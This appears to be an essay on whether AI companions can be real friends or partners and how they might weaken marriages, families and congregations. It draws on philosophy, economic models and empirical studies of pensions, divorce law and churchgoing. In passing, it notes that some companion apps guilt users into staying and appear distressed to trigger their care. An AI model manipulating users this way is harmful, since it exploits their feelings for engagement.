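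Helton openly presumes that language models have no interests of their own. A commenter on the post objected that if a model had desires, satisfying or frustrating them might be enough to give it interests. Another replied that researchers can in principle explain everything a model does by the functions it learned to optimise, without mentioning desires. Helton agreed, and added that the human visual system also learns and predicts in complicated ways, although nobody thinks it wants anything. This is a fair reason to doubt that today's models have desires, but it isn't decisive, because a person whose brain could be fully explained in mechanical terms would still have desires. Helton's argument works if models have no interests, which is the common view and perhaps the likelier one.

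Helton also has to explain why the user's devotion is not enough, whatever it is directed at. The answer is that friendship is valuable partly because each friend can receive the other's care. That seems right. A man who keeps writing to a pen friend, not knowing that she has died, is as devoted as before, but they are no longer looking after each other.

The philosopher John Danaher has defended friendship with robots. He argues that nobody observes a human friend's motives directly, so a machine that consistently behaved like a friend would give us the same grounds for calling it one. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* replies that this confuses the evidence for a friendship with what a friendship is. Its example is Ala, who behaves like a friend to Pia only because her social status protects his own. Most people would say that Ala is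 not a good friend, but this may be partly because they expect him to leave if Pia loses her status. If an AI system treated its user well in all circumstances, even when this cost the provider money, Danaher's case would be much harder to dismiss. Some companion apps make users feel guilty for leaving, which falls far short of that standard.

### Finite time and favourite children

Symons and Sanwoolu ask what would be missing if an AI companion talked exactly as a person does. Part of their answer is that human beings are finite, so a person who spends an evening with a friend gives up every other way of spending it. In the film *Her*, a lonely writer named Theodore falls in love with his operating system, Samantha, then learns that she is talking to thousands of people at once and gives up nothing to talk to him. Even a man who fakes love for his own ends gives up his time, and he might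 come to feel the love he is faking.

This explains well why an AI system cannot choose someone in the way that a friend can. It is less convincing about love in general. A mother with one child and endless free time would not love the child less, and her love would not be worth less to the child. Developers could also build in scarcity, as Symons and Sanwoolu acknowledge, by limiting how many close relationships a companion can have or by making it tire. But a user who knew that the company could lift the limit at any time might not feel especially valued. Symons and Sanwoolu reply that limits would not be enough, because close relationships also call for judgement about particular obligations.

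A parent has to weigh what she owes her child against what she owes everyone else. She may take a forgotten lunch to her child at school without dividing it among all the hungry pupils, but she should not bribe a college to admit him. Symons and Sanwoolu imagine Parentbot, a system that acts as a parent to a very large number of users and treats each one as its favourite. When two of them compete for the same prize, it can support both, or it can arrange a fair result and stop treating either as special. But two human parents whose children compete also work against each other, and nobody doubts their love because of it. The difficulty is serious only if a single system manages all the copies of Parentbot together.

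They add a technical argument. Developers train a model by adjusting it to improve a single number, its score on an objective function. Symons and Sanwoolu conclude that such a system has to measure every kind of value on one scale, whereas a person can decide that loyalty comes before fairness today. This is the weakest part of their case, because training a model with a single number does not imply that the trained model uses a single scale when somebody asks it about the lunch. Natural selection also worked by something close to a single measure, reproductive success, and it produced parents who agonise over such questions.

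### The third party in the conversation

Lange asks who controls the relationship, setting aside the question of the AI's inner life. Commitment, openness and reconciliation make sense between two people only if what each contributes comes from that person, and no outsider can rewrite how either behaves or replace one of them while the relationship officially continues. Human friendships normally meet these conditions. So does the relationship between a child and a nanny, because the parents can set the bedtime and dismiss her but cannot edit her temperament. A relationship with a companion app does not meet them, because the provider can edit the companion's temperament.

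In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual roleplay from its companion app Replika, and users described their companions as cold and distant afterward. They could complain to the companion, but Luka had made the decision. Lange compares this to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with words that Cyrano supplies to the handsome Christian. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, Christian could not answer for the words, and she could not reach their author by speaking to him. Lange concludes that, unless something outweighs it, it is wrong to design a product that encourages people to expect commitment while the provider keeps the power to change the companion. Restoring the old Replika would have been another product decision by Luka, not an apology from a partner.

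This argument does not depend on what the AI is like inside, so it would still hold if Helton's presumption turned out to be false. A companion with real feelings would be in an even worse position if a company could rewrite them. But the argument is more about firms than about machines. Lange accepts that it would not apply to a companion running on the user's own computer, under her control. Luka could not alter such a companion, but the user could edit it whenever it disagreed with her, and it is hard to see how it could then choose her or forgive her.

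### Worth having without being friendship

All these arguments could be right and still not persuade many users. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, whose book *Artificially Yours* appeared in May 2026, is the most sympathetic to these users. In Sventek's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, she says that an ideal friendship requires people who care about each other for their own sake, which today's chatbots cannot do. But many human friendships also fall short of the ideal, and they are still useful or fun, or teach people something about themselves. Chatbots can sometimes be good in these ways. According to Open Forum, she treats friendship as a bundle of values and thinks Aristotle was too strict in keeping usefulness out of it; asking a friend to help you move house, for example, does not spoil the friendship.

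Users' reports strengthen this reply. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend or anyone else except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked the assistant below every human relationship. It would be odd to tell the Replika users that they are getting nothing. They may also know what they are talking to, so we can't just call them deceived.

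The reports cannot establish that anything cares about these people. According to Open Forum, Tiberius distinguishes being loved from feeling loved. Most people do seem to want both. A husband who learned that his wife had been acting for twenty years would not be consoled by the fact that he had felt loved. It is harder to say how much the difference should matter to someone who knew from the start and has nobody else, and I doubt that philosophy can settle that for them.

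Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that treating a chatbot as a friend involves a loss even if the user knows the truth about it and the comfort outweighs the loss. Helton holds that the capacity for friendship is central to what makes human beings valuable, and that directing it at a chatbot thwarts it because the attempt is bound to fail, much as a person who blocks your way on the pavement thwarts your freedom of movement. A commenter replied that a man who ties his own legs together for a joke has wronged nobody, so a person who knowingly treats a chatbot as a friend to feel less lonely may not be thwarted either. This seems a good objection, and it leaves Helton's argument with force only for users who are trying to have a friend. The commenter suspected that the better worry was that people's skills at friendship might decline.

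### Does it do people good to be needed?

Most of this discussion concerns what users receive. De Freitas points out that people also have a separate motivation to protect and comfort others, which companion apps can trigger by appearing distressed. So it matters whether looking after someone is good for the person who does it.

The best-known evidence that giving support is good for the giver comes from a 2003 study of 423 older married couples in the Detroit area by the psychologist Stephanie Brown and colleagues. They recorded how much support each person gave and received, and then who died over the next five years. People who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours were less likely to die, as were those who gave their spouses emotional support. Once the researchers took giving into account, receiving support made no difference to survival.

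People who are well enough to help others might have lived longer anyway. Brown and colleagues adjusted for health, mood and personality, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. In 2013 Michael Poulin and colleagues, including Brown, reported that stressful events predicted death only among people who had not helped others in the previous year. This fits the idea that helping protects people from stress, but it is not independent confirmation because the data came from the same Detroit project.

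Being needed in moderation is probably good for many people, but nobody has shown that it lengthens their lives. A 2013 review by Caroline Jenkinson and colleagues pooled five studies that followed people over time and found that volunteers had about a 22% lower risk of dying. However, the experiments they reviewed did not confirm the benefits to health and well-being that such studies suggested. Heavy obligations can also do harm. In 1999 Richard Schulz and Scott Beach reported that older people who felt strained by caring for a disabled spouse were 63% more likely to die within four years than people whose spouses were not disabled.

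None of these studies involved AI. An AI companion that seems to need someone might provide some of the benefit if it comes from the helper's feelings, but will not if the benefit comes from getting out of the house and seeing the patient improve. De Freitas predicts that users who feel responsible for a companion will have less care to spare for people, a hypothesis that still needs testing.

People who don't use AI themselves can also lose the chance to be needed. If everyone else in a congregation asks an AI assistant about their medicines, they get quicker answers, but the retired nurse they used to ask gets fewer calls. She cannot make up for that by getting an assistant of her own.

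## How do shared stakes and the cost of leaving sustain families?

The nurse gets fewer calls, but she still has her congregation and her pension. Family members once depended on one another for most of their livelihood, and nearly all of that dependence had disappeared before chatbots existed.

### The jobs that families lost

For most of history, people married more to get the right in-laws than the right partner, as the historian Stephanie Coontz explains in Cato Unbound's *The Future of Marriage* (2008). Marriage turned strangers into relatives, who then had reasons to help one another.

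In Cato Unbound's *Marriage and the Market*, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers explain this history by what markets could not yet do. Where contract law worked badly, people did business with their kin, because families could hold relatives to their word. Relatives also lent one another capital and cared for one another in sickness and old age. Hardly anyone sold cooked meals or childcare, so one spouse, usually the wife, specialised in providing them at home.

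Corporations, banks and welfare states gradually took over most of this work. Shops sold clothes for less than it cost to make them at home, and washing machines shortened the housework. As women's wages rose, couples gave up more income by keeping one spouse at home full-time. Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that couples now marry mainly for the pleasure of doing things together, from watching films to bringing up children, which they call "hedonic marriage". They do not think this kind of marriage is doomed, and American divorce rates had been falling for about three decades when they wrote.

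*Does Marriage Have a Future?* (Spar, 2025) describes the same change as the unbundling of a package deal, and extends it from the Industrial Revolution to AI girlfriends. In the conclusion, reprinted in A Learning Day's *Does marriage have a future?* (2025), Spar and Aryanna Garber expect that fewer people will marry, and that those who do will increasingly marry for love. Spar goes further in Harvard Gazette's *Is marriage worth saving?*, saying that love is now the only reason to marry. That is an exaggeration, since couples still share rent and nurse each other through illness, and Spar says in the same conversation that marriage is almost certainly good for children. But company is a much larger part of what a spouse offers than it was in 1800.

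### What a pension did to the household

In 1880, 46% of retired American men aged 65 or over lived in a household headed by one of their children or another relative. By 1940 the share was 22%, and by 1990 it was 5%. Costa (1998) points out in *Displacing the Family* that more than half of this decline came before 1940, when Social Security had barely begun to pay pensions.

Costa used an older pension to test whether money was the reason. In 1910 the federal government paid Union veterans of the Civil War an average of about $172 a year, roughly 30% of what a manufacturing worker earned. Costa compared 361 retired veterans whose pensions differed, allowing for their age, health, former occupation and changes in marital status. Those with a 10% larger pension were nearly 8% less likely to live as dependants in a relative's home. Costa estimates that without pensions, 36% of the veterans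 would have lived this way instead of 20%. Among retired men who had not served, the share was 32%.

Confederate veterans help test whether soldiering, rather than income, had made these men independent. They could not get the federal pension, and southern states paid much smaller ones to fewer than a third of them. Among retired men born in the South, 38% of veterans and 36% of other men lived in a relative's household. Among those born in the North, 17% of veterans and 30% of other men did.

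Costa concludes that old people had always preferred to live apart from their children and that more of them had become able to afford it. Costa estimates that rising incomes explain up to 86% of the decline in old people living with their children between 1910 and 1940, although the same calculation gives nonsensical results for later decades. The study records only where people lived, so it cannot show whether veterans who lived apart from their children saw less of them.

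Pensions also affected marriage. A Union soldier's widow lost her pension if she remarried, and Salisbury's *Women's Income and Marriage Markets in the United States* finds that the pension lowered the rate of remarriage by 25% and lengthened the median time to remarriage by three and a half years. It seems that some of these women would otherwise have remarried partly for a husband's income.

When people could get money elsewhere, many gave up the household or husband that had provided it. A pension could not replace a relative's company, however. Factories, banks and pensions each removed a reason to live with relatives, and company became more important among the reasons that remained. AI companions now compete with relatives to provide that company. Few people want one as a partner so far. *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don't Have to Accept Them*, which Bailey and Toscano wrote for an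 institute that promotes marriage, reports that three in four Americans do not want an AI lover. AI companions could still affect the other duties in a family if company helps to sustain them.

### Why one duty can hold up another

Suppose a husband and wife owe it to each other to be decent company and to nurse each other through serious illness. A court will not enforce either duty in any detail. In the simplest economic model, each spouse fulfills these duties because they could otherwise lose what the other provides.

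A spouse who shirks saves some effort once, but the other then stops cooperating, so the shirker loses the surplus from the arrangement in every later year. The surplus is how much better off she is in the arrangement than with her outside option, the best she could do without it. Later years count for less than the present one, partly because people are impatient and partly because the marriage may not last. If each year counts δ times as much as the year before it, losing a surplus of *S* every year from next year onwards means a total loss of δ*S* + δ²*S* + δ³*S* + …, or *S* × δ/(1 − δ). Spouses will keep to their duties if the one-time gain from shirking is no greater than this loss. When δ is 0.8, δ/(1 − δ) is 4, so a shirker stands to lose four times the yearly surplus.

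Being decent company is easy to sustain. A spouse who stopped making the effort would save 5 but lose 40, because the surplus is 10 a year. Nursing is much harder to sustain. In a bad year, a spouse could save 50 in sleep, wages and worry by leaving the other to cope. The promise of care is worth an average of 6 a year to each of them, allowing for the chances of needing care and of having to give it. Breaking that promise would therefore lose her only 24, less than the 50 she would save.

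Now suppose the couple treats a failure in either duty as the end of both. If the wife shirks at all, she might as well shirk both duties, which would save her 55. But she would lose four times 16, or 64, so she keeps both promises. The surplus of 35 from company more than covers the shortfall of 26 from nursing.

| Arrangement | One-time gain from shirking | Yearly surplus | Loss from shirking | Does it hold? |
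|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 5 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Sick care alone | 50 | 6 | 24 | No |
| Both, pooled | 55 | 16 | 64 | Yes |
| Both, pooled, once AI company is available | 55 | 8 | 32 | No |
| Company alone, once AI company is available | 5 | 2 | 8 | Yes |

The last two rows assume that an available AI companion is better than solitude by 8 a year. Husband and wife are as good company as before, but the surplus from their company drops from 10 to 2 because each now has a better alternative than solitude. The pooled arrangement fails, and the nursing ends with it, even though AI provides no nursing.

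This can happen even if neither spouse uses the companion. They still prefer each other's company, by 2, and go on eating supper together, but each is worse off by 6 a year because neither can count on the other in an illness. In the congregation of ten, the visits stopped because members left, whereas here the help stops even though both spouses stay. The pool fails once the surplus from company drops below 7.75, so AI only has to make up a little under a quarter of what the spouse's company adds.

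In 1990, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analyzed pooling among firms that compete in several markets. If two firms can easily keep prices high in one market, the threat of a price war there can stop them from undercutting each other in another, where the temptation is greater. But they also showed that if the firms and markets are all alike, meeting in more markets adds nothing, because the temptation grows as fast as the punishment. Pooling helps the couple only because the threat of losing each other's company is stronger than it needs to be to keep them both providing it, so it can also deter them from letting each other down in other ways.

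In 1999 Giancarlo Spagnolo applied similar reasoning to colleagues who also socialise, so that someone who shirks at work risks losing friends. Chen Cheng, Wei Huang and Yiqing Xing later modelled multiplex ties, with each relationship between two people serving as collateral for the others. They also found that people can keep adding new dealings with those they already know when a stranger would suit them better, which they call a multiplexity trap. A man who goes into business with his brother-in-law because neither dares cheat the other may have passed over a more capable partner.

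In the model, AI company also differs from the earlier competitors. If an insurer pays for a nurse, the nurse takes over the couple's harder duty, and the couple still keep each other company, with 5 against 40. AI company weakens what held the couple to that duty, but the nursing still needs to be done.

People usually nurse a husband or wife out of love. In the model, love makes shirking less tempting, since people gain little by leaving someone they love to suffer. If love reduced the temptation from 50 to 24, care would continue on its own and AI company would not affect it. The marriages at risk are those in which affection is real but not strong enough, perhaps in the third year of a long illness. AI might also make caring easier. An assistant that dealt with the insurer, the appointments and the medicine chart would leave a carer with less to gain by giving up. To keep the pool in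 the table from failing, it would have to reduce the temptation from 50 to 27, a cut of nearly half.

Pooling also has drawbacks. If the burden of nursing rose from 50 to 60, the total temptation of 65 would exceed the loss of 64, and a couple who insisted on all or nothing would lose each other's company too. The threat of losing everything can also make people put up with things that nobody should have to. A wife may find it easier to tell her husband that he drinks too much because he has a lot to lose by walking out. But a husband who can deprive his wife of company, home and income all at once can also use that threat to keep her quiet about being hit.

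### Did easier divorce make couples more cautious?

Nobody can observe δ in a real marriage, so economists have studied what happened when the law made marriages easier to leave. Until the late 1960s, most American states granted a divorce only if both spouses agreed or if one proved that the other was at fault. In 1969 California passed a law that let either spouse end a marriage alone, and many states soon followed. In the model, such a law improves each spouse's outside option and lowers δ by making the marriage less certain to last. Even without the first effect, the couple's pool would fail if δ fell from 0.8 to 0.77, because a shirker would then lose about 54 instead of 64.

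When a wife puts her husband through medical school, she pays now and he repays her later by sharing his salary, so he is most tempted to leave just after he graduates. *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital* (Stevenson 2006, published in a journal in 2007) examined whether couples made fewer investments of this kind once either spouse could end the marriage alone. The study used the 1970 and 1980 censuses to compare changes in states that adopted unilateral divorce between those years with changes in states that did not. It looked only at couples in their first two years of marriage, because longer-married couples had often made their decisions under the old law and easier divorce might have removed the worst marriages from the sample.

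Under unilateral divorce, newlyweds were about 10% less likely to have one spouse working while the other studied. They were 8% more likely to both work full time, and wives were 5% more likely to have a job. Couples were also 6% or 8% less likely to have a child, depending on whether Stevenson allowed for property law differences. These changes are modest in absolute terms. The first, for example, was a fall of 1.3 percentage points.

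Home ownership did not change overall, but it rose in states that stopped considering fault when they divided a couple's property. A house may partly replace the security that the old law provided. *Collateralized Marriage* (Lafortune and Low, 2023) argues that a jointly owned asset can serve as collateral. A partner who gives up earnings to look after children risks a sharp fall in living standards if the marriage ends, and a claim on the house reduces that risk.

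Stevenson's results fit the idea that people put less into a marriage when their spouse can leave, but they do not establish it. Easier divorce may have changed who got married as well as how couples behaved once married, and the study cannot separate the two. Some couples may only have postponed having children. The estimated effect on having children is also small and statistically insignificant until Stevenson adjusts for the couples' age, education and race.

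Stevenson's later paper, *Divorce Law and Women's Labor Supply*, makes the employment results harder to interpret because it reports that unmarried women also joined the workforce in greater numbers after the reforms. They may have been preparing for marriages they could no longer rely on, or something else in those states may have been drawing women into jobs. It is also hard to call a newly married woman's job a loss just because it makes her less dependent on her husband.

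Other research suggests that the terms of leaving matter as much as the right to leave. In *Divorce and Property Division Laws Shape Human Capital Investment*, Blair and Neilson find that both men and women were less likely to complete a bachelor's degree in states with unilateral divorce, especially where the law also required an even split of assets. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of Divorce Laws on the Equilibrium in the Marriage Market* (2024) finds that newlyweds became more similar to each other after the divorce reforms. The study observes this change in the data and attributes it largely to a decline in cooperation and risk sharing within marriage, which it infers from a model.

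### Violence and suicide

The cost of leaving had also kept people in dangerous marriages. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) used the different dates at which 36 states and the District of Columbia changed their divorce laws, with the other 14 states as a comparison.

The evidence on violence comes from two national surveys, from 1976 and 1985, which asked couples how they settled conflicts. The share of wives whose husbands had hit, pushed or otherwise attacked them in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reform states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. On average 11.7% of households reported such violence, so the 4.2-point difference amounts to a fall of around a third. Violence by wives seems to have fallen too, though the estimates vary more with the method.

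Suicide among women declined slowly after the reforms and was 8% to 10% lower on average over the next twenty years, and 16% to 19% lower by the end. The figure of "around 20 percent" in NBER's *Divorce Laws and Family Violence* comes from an earlier draft and refers to the long run. Men's suicide rates showed no clear change. About 10% fewer women were killed by their husbands or other people close to them, but Stevenson and Wolfers warn that this decline may have started before the laws changed.

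Divorce alone could hardly have reduced violence by a third, because the married share of the population fell by only 1% to 2% relative to other states in the decade after a reform. Stevenson and Wolfers argue that many violent spouses must have changed their behaviour because their partners could now credibly threaten to leave. In the model's terms, the better outside option strengthened the person who most wanted to leave, even if she stayed.

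The violence result has a serious weakness because 31 states had already changed their laws by the first survey in 1976, so most of the reform states have no survey data from before the change. The surveys also covered only couples who still lived together, so they cannot show directly how much of the fall came from violent marriages ending.

Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham reanalyzed the same data in *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime* (2022). They reproduced the violence figures almost exactly, but they used the original method and the same two surveys, so the problem of timing remains. They were more doubtful about the suicide result, because the original analysis treated a state's suicide rates in successive years as more independent than they are. When they corrected for this, the estimates for all the years after reform were no longer jointly significant.

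They also objected that, when states reform at different times, the standard method partly compares states that have just changed their law with states that changed theirs years earlier. This misleads if the earlier reforms are still taking effect. Using newer methods that avoid such comparisons, they estimated that female suicide fell by 15% after reform, or by 7% after allowing for other differences between states. The 7% fall was not statistically significant, and neither was any effect on homicide. Assamidanov and colleagues conclude that the laws brought women no net benefit, but this goes too far, because the 7% estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a substantial benefit as well as with none.

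Economists disagree about whether the reforms led to more divorces. Lee and Solon, in *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, found that the answer changes with the choice of statistical method. Making marriages hard to leave probably supported some long-term investments in them, and it probably also helped to keep some people in violent ones. The evidence for each effect is suggestive, and the two effects come from the same feature of the old law, so anyone who defends that feature has to account for both.

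AI companionship would be a narrower change than divorce reform, which altered spouses' right to remarry and their claims on the couple's property. An AI companion offers conversation, which could make a good marriage slightly less attractive. It would do much less for a wife who stays with a violent husband because she has no money and nowhere to live.

### In-laws and the AI spouse

A marriage also creates duties to people outside it. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong makes these duties central to a case against letting people marry AI systems. Cheong imagines an AI companion, Amer, who has almost every virtue. She is devoted to one man, feels emotions, never forgets and never means harm. The man, Brad, is a rich and lonely novelist who lives with her for three decades and is happier for it.

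Cheong objects that Brad has gained a partner but no in-laws. When two people marry, their families begin to share holidays, illnesses and money troubles, and grandchildren give both sides a reason to stay on good terms. Same-sex couples also join two families, and Cheong sees this as the decisive difference between their marriages and Brad's. Relatives and neighbours may also notice when one spouse is mistreating the other. If two people with no living relatives marry, they still have friends and colleagues who expect them to look after each other.

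The other main objection is that the relationship isn't reciprocal. The law gives spouses privileges because both accept burdens, but nobody could sue Amer for abandoning Brad or failing to support him. Amer also cannot choose to leave, and Cheong holds that a bond only one party can end is a service. The pooling model also supports the objection, since a husband who neglects his wife's mother risks losing his wife's goodwill and much else that depends on it. Brad takes no such risk with Amer, so their life together cannot hold him to duties he would rather avoid.

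Marriage today may do less for wider ties than Cheong supposes. The historical examples come from a time when in-laws brought access to grazing land and fishing rights. In 2006 the sociologists Naomi Gerstel and Natalia Sarkisian reported that married Americans were less likely than unmarried ones to keep in touch with their parents and siblings, or to spend time with neighbours and friends. In the Harvard Gazette, the psychiatrist Richard Schwartz describes a small study of fathers of young children who tried to be fully committed to both work and family. Almost all of them lost touch with their friends. Marriage adds in-laws but takes time away from other relationships. These comparisons cannot settle how AI partners would affect wider ties. Single people may see more of their friends because they have no partner at home, and someone with an AI partner might have neither in-laws nor that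 reason to go out.

Cheong's story is less one-sided than the argument. Brad had cut himself off from his family long before he bought Amer. After long conversations with her, he adopts his orphaned nephew, the largest duty he ever takes on, and hires two neighbours to help. But the boy's maternal grandparents later go to court, claiming that Brad has kept them away for ten years. A human wife might have invited the grandparents herself, and her mother might have asked why they never came.

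The argument about in-laws also explains what Brad lacks better than it justifies a legal rule. If the state refuses to marry him to Amer, he still lives with her and has no in-laws. The refusal would protect family networks only if legal recognition led people who would otherwise have married a person to choose an AI partner, which is possible but untested. Cheong's argument from reciprocity is firmer because it does not depend on how many people would make that choice. Brad can meet most of his practical needs, such as medical decisions and provision for the boy, through advance directives, powers of attorney and trusts. Cheong recommends these, and none of them requires a court to treat Amer as owing him anything.

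## What do congregations provide that members could not get separately?

A congregation has even less hold over its members than spouses have over each other. It cannot legally compel a member to take her turn on the visiting rota, and she can stop attending without telling anyone. Yet in the second half of the twentieth century, many strict American churches grew while churches that asked less of their members shrank. The strict ones asked members to give up alcohol, donate a tenth of their income or dress differently from their neighbours.

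### Why a costly rule can help the people who keep it

In *Sacrifice and stigma*, the economist Iannaccone (1992) modelled religion as a club good, which members produce for one another and outsiders do not get. Many club goods, such as swimming pools, get worse with crowding, but a hymn sounds better when more people sing it with conviction. A member who mumbles through the service and leaves before the washing-up makes the congregation a little worse for everyone else. The church cannot easily charge her for this, because nobody can measure how sincerely she prays.

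A church can, however, ask for something that everyone can see. Suppose a church has ten members. Five keen members each put in five hours a week, and five casual members each put in one. Giving an hour lowers a member's own welfare by 4 points, but every member gains 10 points for each hour that the average member puts in. The church then forbids alcohol and Sunday football. The rule lowers a keen member's welfare by only 5 points, since she spends most of her free time with church people anyway, but it would lower a casual member's by 50.

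| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from the average member | 3 | 5 |
| Value of church life to each member | 30 | 50 |
| A keen member nets | 30 − 20 = 10 | 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 |
| A casual member nets | 30 − 4 = 26 | Leaves, because staying would cost more than it is worth |

The rule produces nothing itself, and a strange rule would work as well as a sensible one. It works because it is hardest on the people who contribute least. The keen members come out ahead as long as the rule's burden on each of them is less than 20. But the casual members lose more than the keen members gain. All ten together net 180 without the rule, whereas the five who remain under it net a total of 125. The model explains why a strict church can satisfy its members, but it gives a town no reason to want all its churches to be strict.

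A rule can also change how much the remaining members put in. *Exporting Christianity* follows Iannaccone in assuming that strict doctrine limits members' access to secular goods and so gives them more reason to take part in church life. Someone who isn't allowed to go to the pub on a Friday has less reason to skip the church supper. If the rule raised the keen members' hours from five to six, each would net 31.

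Strictness would also help a church keep members who could find company elsewhere. An AI companion that gave a keen member a net benefit of 15 would be enough to draw her away without the rule, but it would have to give her more than 25 if the rule were in place. A church could even forbid AI companions. But a ban is a poor test of commitment if nobody can see who breaks it, and a private conversation on a phone is much easier to hide than a beer at a wedding.

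### Does strictness work?

Iannaccone's evidence came mostly from comparing denominations. In 1994 he reported that members of stricter American churches attended more often, gave more money and had more of their close friends in the congregation. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes his conclusion that strictness "increases commitment, raises levels of participation" and lets a group offer its members more.

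Communes provide a harder test because survival is a clear outcome. In 2003, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler compared 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifice from their members lasted longer, but demanding more did not help secular communes last longer. If sacrifice worked only by driving away free riders, it should have helped both kinds. It seems to work better when members share a reason to think it means something.

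Birth rates are another, simpler explanation for the growth of strict churches. In 2001 the sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde attributed about three quarters of conservative Protestants' gains on the more relaxed denominations to conservative members having more children and having them earlier.

McBride (2015) raises a different objection in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, that religious commitment takes time to build. A church that drives away someone who comes only for the supper may lose a person who would have been running the visiting rota in ten years. Strictness can also trap members in a congregation that treats them badly, since they may have given up their outside friends.

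What a member gets from a congregation depends on how much the other members put in, so she cannot buy it separately or keep it going alone. This part of the theory is convincing, and it matters for AI. The theory does not identify which part of religious life makes people better off.

### Faith, friends or turning up

*Religion, Social Networks, and Life Satisfaction* (Lim and Putnam, 2010) draws on interviews with a sample of Americans in 2006 and again the next year. Lim and Putnam concluded that religious people are more satisfied with their lives because they attend services regularly and make friends in their congregations. Among weekly attenders with three to five close friends in the congregation, 33% called themselves extremely satisfied with life. Among weekly attenders with no close friends there, only 19% did, the same share as among people who never went. Private aspects of faith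 made little difference after the researchers accounted for attendance and these friendships.

In Lim and Putnam's study, friends in the congregation made people more satisfied only if religion was also an important part of who they were, so a good choir may not do just as well. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) quotes their conclusion that "praying together seems to be better than either bowling together or praying alone." On this evidence, someone who prays with an app gets the part of religion that does least for satisfaction by itself. Interviewing the same people twice helps, but the study still cannot rule out that contented people make friends more easily.

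Studies have found large differences in mortality between people who attend religious services and people who don't, but these results are harder to interpret. The Nurses' Health Study tracked 74,534 American women from 1992 to 2012. Those who attended a service at least once a week had 33% lower mortality than those who never did, according to *The link between spirituality and longevity*. *Religion, a social determinant of mortality?*, which draws on a ten-year study of older Americans, puts the difference at 40% for people who went more than once a week.

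Participants were not randomly assigned to attend church, and illness may have kept some of them away. The researchers adjusted for health at the start, but no survey measures health completely. *Does Religiosity Reduce Mortality Risk Over the Second Half of Life* cites an earlier review in which attendance was associated with longer life among healthy people but not among those with serious illnesses.

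Lindström and Pirouzifard (2023), in *Religious service attendance and mortality*, examined whether a busier social life could explain the difference. They followed 24,855 adults in southern Sweden who were surveyed in 2008, only 14% of whom had been to a service in the past year. By the end of 2016, those who had been were 25% less likely to have died, allowing for age and sex. The difference fell to 19% after the researchers also allowed for class, health, habits such as smoking, and trust in other people. It fell to 11%, and was no longer statistically significant, when they added twelve other social activities, including union meetings, theatre trips and private parties.

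Lindström and Pirouzifard suggest that social networks may explain the benefit. That may be right, but the final estimate is compatible with anything from a 27% lower risk to a 9% higher one. The role of other activities is also ambiguous. A churchgoer may get invited to more parties because she goes to church, which would make the parties part of the benefit, or she may go to both because she is healthy and energetic. In the study of older Americans, social ties explained only 8% of the difference. Visiting a Swedish church once in a year, perhaps for a wedding, is also very different from having a place on a visiting rota.

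### Friends across class lines

Congregations seem unusually good at fostering friendships between people with different incomes. *Social capital II* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) used Facebook data on 70.3 million Americans aged 25 to 44 to identify where people had met their friends. The study split people into a lower and an upper half by socioeconomic status, which combines measures such as education and neighbourhood income. It tested whether people in the lower half befriended those in the upper half as often as the mix of people in each setting would predict.

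They call the shortfall "friending bias". It averaged 0.17 in neighbourhoods and −0.03 in religious groups, the lowest of the six settings they studied. If 40% of a person's neighbours are in the upper half, a bias of 0.17 means that only about 33% of the friends she makes there will be in the upper half too. In a congregation with the same mix, the figure would be about 41%. Class still makes some difference in congregations, because better-off people have more friends in general, and the bias would be around −0.11 if people ignored class altogether.

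Chetty and colleagues found that churchgoers showed much less bias in their congregations than everywhere else, so something about the setting matters, and congregations do not simply attract people who mix easily. Having a reason to talk that is unrelated to their jobs may help members mix, although the data cannot show this.

Friendships between richer and poorer members are a by-product of congregational life, since few people choose a church to make them. They may be valuable, because children from poorer families tend to do better in places where rich and poor are more often friends. An AI assistant can explain how to apply for a job at a hospital, but it can't mention the applicant to a colleague there, as a surgeon in the same congregation could. However, richer and poorer Americans mostly attend different congregations, so congregations produce fewer of these friendships than they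 could.

### When the shops opened on Sunday

These comparisons would be easier to interpret if something had changed people's churchgoing without changing their health or character. The repeal of blue laws, which banned most shops in many American states from opening on Sundays, came close to doing that. A 1961 Supreme Court ruling made the laws easier to challenge, and over the next thirty years states repealed them at different times and for varied reasons, including court battles and lobbying by retailers.

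*The Church vs. the Mall* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2006; journal version 2008) compared Christians in ten states that repealed their blue laws, which restrict Sunday commerce, between 1973 and 1998 with Christians in six states whose laws did not change in that period. Repeal lowered attendance by about 5% on the survey's scale. The share who went every week fell by 15%, but the share who never went did not rise. Hungerman explained in Christianity Today's *Blue Law Special* that weekly attenders might start coming monthly, and monthly attenders only at Christmas and Easter.

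Church attendance had not begun to fall in the two years before repeal, which makes it less likely that states repealed the laws because people had already lost interest in church. People also did not leave sports clubs, political clubs or other secular groups after repeal, as they might have if they were losing interest in joining groups generally.

Donations to religion also fell, by about a quarter, although this estimate relies on only three states' repeals and its statistical significance depends on the method. There is firmer evidence of a 6% fall in spending per member, from the accounts of four large denominations covering fifteen states and fifty years. Giving to other charities did not fall, so people had not simply become less generous.

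Gruber and Hungerman then used a survey that asked young people about their churchgoing in 1979, before many of the repeals, and reinterviewed them over the following years. This let them compare attenders with non-attenders in the same state and year, which rules out anything that affected everyone in a state equally. On average, 32% of those who had attended reported having six or more drinks at one sitting in the past month, compared with 40% of those who had not. Repeal raised the figure for attenders by 5.5 percentage points relative to non-attenders, more than half of that gap.

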